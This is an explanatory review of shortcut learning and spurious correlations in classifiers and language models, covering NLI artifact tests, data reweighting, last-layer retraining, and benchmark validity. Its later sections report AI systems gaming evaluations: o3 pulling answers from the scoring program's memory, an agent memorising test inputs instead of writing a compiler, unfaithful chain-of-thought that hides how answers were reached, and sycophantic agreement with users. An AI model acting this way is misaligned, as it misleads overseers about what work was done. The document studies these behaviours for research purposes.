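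Two researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI, where it scored 91% with both the premise and the hypothesis and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then selected 300 test pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended labels.

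The table gives the accuracy of the RoBERTa model that read both sentences.

| Correct label before the edit | Now entailment | Now neutral | Now contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer before and after the edit, so it would fail on every pair it had originally got right. RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it must have used the premise. A bag-of-words model with access to both sentences scored only 16%, so the edits had not introduced word cues that made the new labels easy to guess.

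The hypothesis may still have influenced the model too much. Srikanth and Rudinger describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was only 42% for pairs that changed from neutral to entailment. The average is also well below the 91% on ordinary test pairs. The cues in the hypotheses may have led the model to predict the old label, or the edited pairs may be harder. Comparing them with similarly edited pairs whose hypotheses contain no cue would help to separate these explanations. The paper's title also makes a stronger claim than its conclusion, which describes partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs" that a model might be ignoring the context.

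### Random premises

Editing premises by hand limits an experiment to a few hundred examples. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* instead replaced one half of each input with the same half of another, randomly chosen example. A hypothesis about shuffling men might get a premise about a barking dog, which makes the correct label neutral. The paper defines attentiveness as the percentage of pairs originally labeled entailment or contradiction by a model for which the model's answer changed after the replacement.

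They tested models on ten datasets and compared attentiveness with the strength of the partial-input baseline.

- On RTE, a small inference dataset, the best baseline beat the most common label by only 10.5 points. The fully trained models had an attentiveness of 97% to 100%.
- On MNLI, the best baseline gained about 26 points, and attentiveness ranged from 47% to 82%.
- On three reading comprehension datasets, the baselines gained between 32 and 71 points, yet attentiveness was above 95%.

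When the baseline scored poorly, models mostly used both halves of the input, but a high baseline score did not predict that models would ignore one half. The reading comprehension datasets had the strongest cues, yet the models trained on them still used both halves.

The models might have scored low on MNLI even if they normally read the premise. Workers wrote every MNLI hypothesis with its premise in view, so a pair with nothing in common is unlike anything in the training data, and a model might handle it badly for that reason. In one experiment, adding random pairs labelled neutral to the training data of T5-large, a language model, raised its attentiveness from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 89.3%. The two versions therefore used different decision rules even though their i.i.d. accuracy was the same.

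High scores need care too. A model that equates word overlap with entailment would pass this test, because random pairs share few words.

When the researchers ran the same test on GPT-3, they put solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model on MNLI. Its attentiveness fell from 92.9% with no examples to 62.0% with three examples of each label, although its accuracy improved. GPT-3's parameters had not changed, so a model's dependence on a cue can vary with the prompt, as shape bias did in vision-language models.

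### Strong associations that a model doesn't use

Ravuru and Srivastava tested individual cues in MNLI, whereas partial-input tests cover everything in half of an input. A language model proposed patterns and wrote each one as a short test that a computer could run on any sentence pair. They checked which patterns were statistically associated with a label and kept ten. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checked the result. They counted a cue as used if removing it lowered the trained classifier's probability for the associated label by enough.

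BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of the associated label are about ten times as high when this combination is present, compared with 2.86 times for "never" alone. The strength of an association in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model depends on it.

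An edit that removes one pattern usually changes something else too, and when a sentence contained several of the patterns, the edit removed them all at once. The drop in probability is therefore an upper bound on the effect of any one cue. Ravuru and Srivastava also checked 100 accepted edits and found that six had changed the correct label.

They ran the same procedure on two collections of film reviews with BERT. None of the 13 sentiment cues that appeared often enough to test counted as used. They regard this as the right result, because words such as "delightful" are what the task is about. But a classifier of film reviews presumably does respond to such words, so the result is better evidence that no single cue is indispensable than that BERT ignores them. An edit that has to keep a review positive will tend to replace one positive expression with another, and the classifier can use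 the replacement.

### Balanced words and a biased model

All the experiments above tested models that were already trained. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, changed the training data and checked whether the model changed too. They use "bias" to mean a correlation between a feature and a label, and they wanted to remove thousands of these correlations at once.

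Their method gives every training example a weight, which determines how much it counts in training. For each word that occurs at least 100 times, the weights should make the labels equally common:

total weight of examples with the word and a given label / total weight of examples with the word = 1 / number of labels

In SNLI, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs. To balance that word alone, the 13 would need two-thirds of the total weight, so each would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Balancing every word at once is much harder, because changing a pair's weight affects all the words in it. Serrano and colleagues used an optimisation program to get as close to balance as possible.

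Serrano and colleagues also tested the trained models for bias. For each word, they divided the test examples containing it into those with its usual label and those with any other label. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 usual examples right and 60 of 100 unusual ones. If the 150 correct answers were scattered at random among the 200 examples, the probability of at least 90 falling in the usual group, called the p-value, would be roughly one in a million. They pooled the 50 words most strongly associated with each label and calculated one p-value for each model.

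They trained RoBERTa-large three times each on the original data and the reweighted data. The second and third columns below give the average gap between a word's label proportions and perfect balance.

| Dataset | Gap before | Gap after | p-values, original data | p-values, reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 10⁻³⁵ to 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 0.154 | 0.047 | 10⁻²⁶ to 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁵ |
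| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.26 to 0.76 |

On SNLI and QQP, the evidence of bias became weaker but remained overwhelming. (They also tried MNLI, where reweighting made the average gap larger, so they did not train models on it.)

The remaining bias might have come from the huge amount of other text RoBERTa had already learned from. Serrano and colleagues therefore trained simpler networks, called LSTMs, from scratch. They found strong evidence of bias in these networks on all three datasets, with or without reweighting. On QQP, the evidence was stronger after reweighting. The p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶², although the paper describes the p-values as rising.

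One explanation is that the bias survived in longer phrases. In a random sample of 200 two-word phrases per dataset, reweighting made the average imbalance worse, from 0.059 to 0.122 on SNLI and from 0.134 to 0.173 on QNLI. A model could learn from these phrases and keep treating the single words as cues. Schwartz and Stanovsky had predicted this difficulty with balancing. Another explanation is a lack of variety. Reweighting thirteen sentences with "nobody" adds no new examples, so a model has little from which to learn how the word behaves under other labels. Serrano and colleagues discuss both explanations, but their experiments don't separate them.

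The experiment shows that researchers can't conclude a model is unbiased from better-balanced words in its training data, but not that a model stays biased even when its data is clean. On SNLI the average gap fell by only 30%, though it fell further for the words used to test the models. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not its size, and it gets smaller with more test examples. Unusual examples may also be harder or worse labelled, so even an unbiased model might do worse on them.

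### When changing the data does change the model

Serrano and colleagues go further and suggest that altering existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias. Later experiments with a language model show that it can be enough, at least for a narrow cue. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a chat assistant whose developers have released all the data from its later training. In about 250 of those examples, the reply corrects a false premise in the question, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The finished model also rejects true premises in questions of the same form, and denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

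Murray and colleagues trained new versions with different numbers of these corrections and of added examples that answer questions about real inventions. Removing corrections or adding true cases made the models reject fewer true facts, while all the versions still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The researchers varied only the data, so this is good evidence that the examples caused the behaviour. Unlike reweighting, adding true cases also gives the model new sentences to learn from. The experiment covers only training on example answers, and the researchers found preliminary signs that later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken such habits.

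In another experiment, Murray and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the questions. One of Tülu 3's mathematics collections often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65% of its answers call a Python algebra tool. Tülu 3 can't run this tool, so it makes up the output. When they added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions, the model used the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

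They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of another part of the training data, where the prompts call for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder. But the two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than retraining with different examples.

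A model can learn a habit from very little data. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples teach Tülu 3 that the institute Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models. An audit that ranked cues by frequency would probably miss this one. Further training doesn't necessarily remove such associations. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) describes associations between sentence patterns and subject areas in language models that had already gone through many rounds of training and alignment.

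### Encoded information and used information

A model can depend on the wrong cue even when it has also learned the right one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed this with the waterbird and landbird pictures. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handles worst, then replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and tested the same networks again.

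| Training pictures | Normal backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and background unrelated | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% of pictures | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network's training data contained no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. The network misclassified most pictures in its worst group, but when the background was removed, it classified the birds almost as well as the other networks did.

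The network in the last row saw only grey backgrounds during training on the task, so it could not have learned from that training that water goes with waterbirds. It still scored only 75.2% on its worst group, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar or distracting backgrounds can evidently lower worst-group accuracy as much as a learned correlation does, so a low score is weaker evidence of a learned correlation than it is usually taken to be.

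The reason a network can know the bird and still get it wrong lies in how it reaches an answer. Its earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two numbers. The first is +1 for a waterbird's shape and −1 for a landbird's, and the second is +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. The network answers "waterbird" if the total is positive:

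score = 1 × shape + 2 × background

A waterbird on land gets 1 − 2 = −1, so the network classifies it as a landbird. On a grey background it gets 1 + 0 = 1, and the network classifies it correctly. The network encoded the correct shape both times, but on land the background outweighed it. Changing the second weight from 2 to 0 would fix the error without the network learning anything new about birds.

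A network encodes information if someone can recover it from the network's internal numbers, and uses that information if changing it would change the output. A classifier trained on the repaired network's two numbers could still recover the background perfectly, so the network encodes it, but the output no longer depends on it. Recovering a cue from a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

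Kirichenko and colleagues turned the repair into deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer retraining on balanced groups that Delzer and Bender later tested.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
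| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The large improvements on the first two datasets show that much of the needed information was already there. Overall accuracy fell because the cues help on most examples, as in rule M for cows and camels.

The bird networks had first trained on ImageNet, so some of their ability to recognize birds may have come from that training. But Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without it. They made pictures with an easy cue in the top half (the digit 0 or 1) and a harder one in the bottom half (such as a coat or a dress). When the two always agreed in training, the network relied on the digit and scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. When the bottom half showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than digits, a new last layer did poorly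 unless some training pictures broke the correlation.

Retraining only the last layer is not always sufficient. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on repainted pictures raised its shape bias from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on them produced a shape bias of 81%. Ravuru and Srivastava found that last-layer retraining worked best of all the methods they tried on toxic comments but did not help BERT on natural language inference. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical data and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

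### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

When a model uses a cue, the cue may only add to evidence from the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) asks when a cue alone is enough to produce the answer, and distinguishes three cases.

- A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but can also appear without it, as a bird feeder does with hummingbirds.
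- It becomes spurious when a classifier picks it up as a feature of the class.
- It is harmful if it alone makes the classifier name the class when the object is absent.

In this usage, "spurious" describes a feature that a trained model relies on. A bird feeder that no classifier had learned to use would be merely correlated with the label. Audits of language data apply the word to the data instead. Gardner and colleagues call the correlation between a single word and a label spurious before anyone trains a model, and Ravuru and Srivastava treat "spurious correlation" and "data artifact" as synonyms. The sentence "this dataset contains 300 spurious features" is therefore a claim about models only in the first usage.

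Harmful features come in two types. In a spurious class extension, the classifier assigns a class to pictures that don't belong to it, for example by labelling a bird feeder with no bird as a hummingbird. An i.i.d. test may never reveal this, because its pictures of feeders usually contain hummingbirds. A spurious shared feature appears with two classes, but more often with one. In ImageNet, jets of water appear more often with fireboats than with fountains, so classifiers label some fountains as fireboats. This causes errors on an i.i.d. test. A feature can be of both types. The feeder is an example, because some classifiers also labelled pictures of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds.

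To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues took the inputs to a classifier's last layer and looked for the main directions in which they vary among pictures of one class. One direction for hummingbirds corresponded to feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training pictures. One person inspected ten directions for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

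They then collected real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 pictures for each of 100 features. For each class they calculated the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a random picture of the real object higher than a random picture of the feature alone. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

| Classifier | Trained only on ImageNet | First trained on a larger version with about 21,000 classes |
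|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

The classifier used to find the features scored only 0.630. Training on the larger collection helped, possibly because it has a separate class for bird feeders, but did not solve the problem.

These pictures are stronger evidence about models than a heatmap, because they show that the feature is enough to trigger the class. They don't show how often it does so. Neuhaus and colleagues included a picture only if at least two of four chosen classifiers wrongly predicted the class, so we can learn little from the set about feeders in general. The selection may also put those four classifiers at a disadvantage when they are compared with others.

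*Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how often the pictures fool other classifiers. Each figure is the share of pictures without the object that a classifier still assigned to the class.

| Classifier | Hummingbird | Freight car | Flagpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 93% | 99% | 100% |
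| ResNet-50, first set of weights | 60% | 73% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, second set of weights | 37% | 89% | 97% |
| ViT-B | 33% | 83% | 97% |

The classifiers in the second and third rows have the same design, but the second set of weights was better on hummingbirds and worse on freight cars. Neuhaus and colleagues attribute the features mainly to the training set rather than the classifier. The flagpole pictures fit that view well, but the differences between classifiers on hummingbirds are large enough that the classifier matters too.

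A feature's name can also be too broad. One classifier called a red flower a hummingbird. MaungMaung and colleagues found that the answer changed when they recoloured the flower, and that a backpack in the flower's style was not classified as a hummingbird. The cue in that picture was therefore narrower than "flower" or "red".

### Benchmarks that disagree

Researchers have developed many methods to reduce models' reliance on unwanted cues, and they compare these methods on a few standard datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the datasets rank the methods differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same problem. In published results, deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of objects in varied settings. Across all the methods, scores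 on these two datasets were negatively correlated.

Bell and colleagues argue that a benchmark's difficulty depends on how strongly the cue correlates with the label, but also on how easily a model can learn the cue and how easily it can learn the intended task. They give the example of a network that takes only greyscale input, which can't exploit a correlation between colour and label in a set of coloured digits, however strong it is.

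They therefore measure difficulty with two trained models. One trains normally, and the other gives extra weight to examples from small groups, which penalises it for using the cue. Then

K = log [ P(correct labels given the reweighted model) / P(correct labels given the normal model) ]

where both probabilities are for the worst group in the test data. If K is high, discouraging use of the cue helps a lot, so the cue was a large part of the difficulty. K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++. Models do badly on some groups in NICO++, but evidently not mainly because of the cue. This makes the conflicting rankings less puzzling, since the two benchmarks pose different problems.

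Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a useful benchmark. Normal training should produce unequal accuracy across groups, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar K should agree. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds, met none of the three. MultiNLI met the first two but not the third, and its K was −0.15 with BERT. Bell and colleagues blame MultiNLI's later use rather than its makers, who built it to test inference.

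The third requirement has the weakest support, because it rests on a small number of benchmarks and K itself comes from reweighting, one of the methods under comparison. Bell and colleagues got almost identical values of K with Group DRO, but that method was also in the comparison. They advise choosing the method that does best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of the new dataset. This gave the best result for five of eight datasets, usually by a small margin. On a collection of household photographs from around the world, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58.7% to 59.3%.

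The table lists what each experiment held fixed and the inference it blocks.

| Experiment | Held fixed | Inference it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Srikanth and Rudinger: new premises | The trained model and the hypotheses | The hypothesis gives away the label, so the model ignores the premise |
| *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness*: random premises | The trained model and half of each input | A stronger partial-input baseline means a less attentive model |
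| Ravuru and Srivastava: cues edited out | The trained model and, as far as possible, the meaning | A strong association in the data means that the model uses it |
| Serrano and colleagues: new weights | The training texts, labels and procedure | Better-balanced words mean an unbiased model |
| Murray and colleagues: examples added or removed | The rest of the training | Reweighting fails, so changing the data can't help |
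| Kirichenko and colleagues: new last layer | All earlier layers | The output depends on the background, so the network hasn't learned the bird |
| Neuhaus and colleagues: feature without object | The trained classifiers | High test accuracy means that the classifier needs to see the object |
| MaungMaung and colleagues: four classifiers | The test pictures | A feature that fools one classifier fools them all |
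| Bell and colleagues: several benchmarks | The methods compared | The best method on one benchmark is the best on another |

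## Tests of language models and agents: shortcuts without a known training set

Murray and colleagues could trace Tülu 3's behaviors to particular training examples because its developers had released the data. Outsiders can't do this for most leading language models. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. Nobody outside the company can count how often a cue appears with a particular answer in that mix.

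When the training set is unknown, evaluators cannot use the top row of the grid. They can still change a prompt or a task and see whether the answer changes, which supports a claim about the model. But they can only infer that the model learned the behavior from a correlation in its training data. Researchers still use the word "shortcut", now for at least four things.

| What "shortcut" refers to | Example | Correlation in the training data | Where the fault lies |
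|---|---|---|---|
| A correlation that the model learned | Agreeing with the user's opinion | Shown where researchers plant it, otherwise assumed | The cue |
| A hint that lets the model skip the reasoning | A professor's supposed answer | Known in toy models, assumed in large ones | The rule |
| A surface heuristic that overrides a condition | Walking to the car wash | Irrelevant | The rule |
| An action that earns the score without doing the task | Tampering with the scoring program | Irrelevant | The goal |

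### Agreeing with the user

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues define shortcuts as correlations in training data that may not hold when the model is in use. Their examples include preferring option A in multiple-choice questions and agreeing with the user. They propose a way to remove a model's dependence on a known cue without retraining the model. An editing program produces one version of the input for each value of the cue, the model answers every version, and the method averages the answers.

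The difficulty is how much weight to give each version. Suppose a model has to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and in its training data 95% of the attorneys were men and 95% of the paralegals were women. If the model has learned these proportions perfectly, and gender and job description are unrelated within each occupation, then

odds of "attorney" = odds from the job description × P(gender given attorney) / P(gender given paralegal)

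The last fraction is 19 for a man and 1/19 for a woman. A job description that favours "attorney" by 4 to 1 should give a probability of 80%, but the model gives 99% if the biography is about a man and 17% if it is about a woman. The unweighted average of the two is 58%. This average doesn't depend on the person's gender and ranks biographies in the right order, but it is too low. To get exactly 80%, the male version would need a weight of 77% and the female version 23%. These are the proportions of men and women with that job description in the training data, which an outsider doesn't know.

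Matton and colleagues estimate the missing weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. Their full method, Select-CTTA, first runs three checks on unlabelled examples and uses equal weights if any check fails. They tested it on six open-weight models with two tasks, classifying biographies and grading solutions to mathematics problems. In the grading task, the cue was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". They fine-tuned the models on data with a planted correlation of 95% and tested them on data that reversed the correlation. They also tested the models without fine-tuning.

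The scores below are averages of AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Neuhaus and colleagues used. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a score below that means the model usually ranks positive examples below negative ones.

| Models | Task | No correction | Select-CTTA | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on planted correlation | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
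| Fine-tuned on planted correlation | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Not fine-tuned | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Not fine-tuned | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

The researchers put the correlation in the fine-tuned models' training data, so it is known to exist. The models without fine-tuning also followed the user's opinion on mathematics, but nobody has shown that opinions and correct answers were correlated in their original training data. The success of the correction doesn't show this either, because averaging over every value of a cue removes dependence on that cue whatever caused the dependence. For these models, Select-CTTA also always selected equal weights, which require no estimate of the training data.

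One check measures how much the model's answer shifts when the cue changes. Under the assumptions above, this shift indicates how strong the correlation was in training. But Ravuru and Srivastava found that models can ignore a strong association and use a weaker one, so for a real model it is safer to treat the shift as a measure of the model's behavior than of its training data.

### Skipping the written steps

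Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. If a prompt mentions that a famous professor favours option C, a model may adopt that answer, even if it is wrong, and then write steps that appear to lead to it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, call such hints "shortcut features".

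They studied the problem in small transformers that they trained from scratch on two million arithmetic examples, such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers start again at 0 after 96, and −1 becomes 96. The first expression is the prompt, the second is the reasoning step and the last number is the answer. In some examples, Wang and colleagues replaced a number in the prompt or the step with a random one but kept the original answer. They chose how often to do this to each, which controlled whether the prompt or the step better predicted the answer.

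To find out which one a trained model used, they let it write the step, replaced the 18 with another number and looked at the final answer. A model that works step by step will calculate from the new number, while one that skips the step will still answer 96.

When few of the steps in the training data were corrupt, the models worked step by step, although they could have calculated the answer directly from the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since using the step leaves one operation to perform and using the prompt alone requires two. Their explanation is supported by a test with more complicated prompts, in which a larger share of the steps had to be corrupt before the models began to skip them. With errors in 1% of prompts and 10% of steps, a model first followed the step, then became uncertain whenever prompt and step disagreed, and finally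 ignored the step. This is good evidence about the cause, because the researchers controlled all the training data.

Their experiment on shortcut features is much weaker. It uses arithmetic modulo 38 and problems of the form

(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

Wang and colleagues treat *c* = 0, 2 or 19 as the shortcut, on the grounds that the answer is then likely to be 0. The answer is always 0 when *c* is 0, and is 0 half the time when *c* is 19. But when *c* is 2, the answer is 0 only about 5% of the time, less often than in the problems as a whole (about 8%).

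They then measured how often the final answer stayed the same after they replaced *d* at random. In the main text, they report that it stayed the same less often on the shortcut problems and interpret this as more skipping, although skipping, as the paper defines it, makes the answer stay the same more often. Even the opposite result would be hard to interpret, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0, so replacing *d* often doesn't change the result of a correct calculation. If the three values of *c* are equally common, a model that always used the written step would keep its answer in about 52% of the shortcut problems, compared with 8% of all problems.

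Unlike a professor's opinion, a zero guarantees the answer in any dataset, so a model is right to use it. If there is a fault, it is that the written steps are not the ones that produced the answer, so someone who checks them learns little about the model. It is still an assumption that large models follow hints because hints accompanied correct answers in training.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, and in a follow-up test of 53 models, only five reliably gave the right answer, which is to drive. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why in *The Model Says Walk*. A short distance is normally a good reason to walk, but here it conflicts with the unstated condition that the car has to be at the car wash.

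They gave seven open-weight models the question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. For each distance they calculated

score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

The score for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as the score for the coffee shop, but from a lower starting point. If the condition had determined the answer, the car wash score would have been negative and roughly the same at every distance. The condition shifted the score against walking by a roughly constant amount, which was usually too little to make it negative at short distances.

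One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did recommend driving to a car wash 100 metres away. But its preference for walking was weak even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so a small effect from the condition was enough to change its answer. Someone who had asked only about the car wash might have concluded that this model reasons about the condition differently from the others.

Li and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the condition. One edit, for example, replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. They measured

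selectivity = P(action the condition requires, when it applies) − P(same action, when it does not)

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of ten models when the condition applied, but only the fourth-best selectivity. The models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash question. They chose the right action 73% of the time on such questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. The human figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

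The pairs also show when a remedy only makes a model more cautious. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, it did no better where a condition applied and chose the unnecessary action 5 percentage points more often where none did. They tried three such instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by just 0.04.

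None of these results depends on where the models learned to associate short distances with walking. Li and colleagues make claims only about the models' behaviour. Distance is a legitimate cue, but the rule weighs it wrongly against the condition.

The rule "always choose the cautious action" comes close to a shortcut in the 2020 sense, because it gets a perfect score on a benchmark where the condition that calls for caution always applies, and fails when the test is edited to remove that condition. But without the training data, an evaluator can report only that the model passes the original test and fails the edited one, not which test is i.i.d. and which is o.o.d.

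### Earning the score without doing the task

Many current systems are agents, which carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running programs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as agents achieving "apparent success while failing to accomplish the true underlying task". Some researchers also describe it in terms of shortcuts. For example, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites a study of agents' exploits titled *Shortcutting the Fix*.

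METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly defines reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) as AI systems getting high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring program or subverting the task's set-up instead of solving the problem. In one example, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. It wrote one that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. A comment in o3's code calls this the "shortcut path".

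METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its collections of tasks, and in about 30% of runs on another collection, RE-Bench. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could see the whole scoring program in the RE-Bench tasks, but those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher, because METR used two methods to find suspicious runs and each missed cases that the other caught.

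The rates also depend on what counts as reward hacking. In one task, o3 often tried to read an answer key that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts, though it acknowledges that they may not be cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reduces this problem by planting known loopholes in 89 coding tasks, so software can detect when an agent uses one.

Reward hacking does not fit the 2020 definition neatly. A classifier that relies on the grass still labels most of the benchmark's cows correctly, and the problem appears only when the test changes. An agent that tampers with the scoring program has not done the task even on the test it passes, and anyone who reads its code can see this without testing it on a different distribution.

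The agent may also know what the intended solution is. After o3 produced a plan to exploit a scoring program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. These later answers don't prove that o3 recognised this when it made the plan. But METR also found explicit reasoning about such exploits in o3's chains of thought when it reviewed runs flagged by a classifier. On some other tasks, o3 consistently judged that its exploits were what the user wanted.

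Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in 80% of runs with the original prompt and 95% of runs with a request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so the increase amounts to three runs and may be due to chance.

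The fault here is in the goal, either because the score doesn't measure what the designers want or because the agent pursues the score despite having information that they want something else. The Pinball agent had only the first problem, because it had no information about how people meant the game to be played.

A measure that looks more like the 2020 definition comes from Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests, and then ran hidden tests on the finished programs. For a database, the visible tests check each command separately, while the hidden tests combine commands in ways that the specification requires. They define

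reward hacking gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps were often large. For the agent Claude Code, the gaps averaged 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code) produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead.

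That table is clearly an exploit, but the gap alone doesn't show that an agent was gaming the tests. An agent that tried to build a working database but failed to make the parts fit together would have the same gap. Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps for weaker models and for longer programs, as one would also expect if the agents simply weren't good enough. METR, by contrast, doesn't count a program that fails because of an honest mistake as a reward hack.

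METR notes that "reward hacking" is a slightly odd name for behaviour in an evaluation, where the model receives no reward. It takes the behaviour as evidence that the model learned to cheat for rewards in training. Only a developer can check this. During the training of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks had accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that related reward hacking had spread to tasks outside the training set. It removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. Training the same model with and without those tasks would be a stronger test of the cause, but METR's explanation is plausible. That explanation concerns which actions earned a reward, not a correlation between a cue and a label.

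### Answers seen in training

Benchmark contamination is a different fault, in which a model has seen the test questions and their answers in training. The model can then answer by recalling the text, without using any cue that would help with a new question. An agent that finds an answer key during a test is not contaminated in this sense, because it hadn't seen the answers in training.

A new set of questions can show whether a model has memorised answers or learned a pattern. For each rule, these are the results one would expect from a model that used only that rule.

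| What the model learned | Original questions | New questions from the same source | Questions on the same skill from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A pattern peculiar to the source | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The skill | Passes | Passes | Passes |

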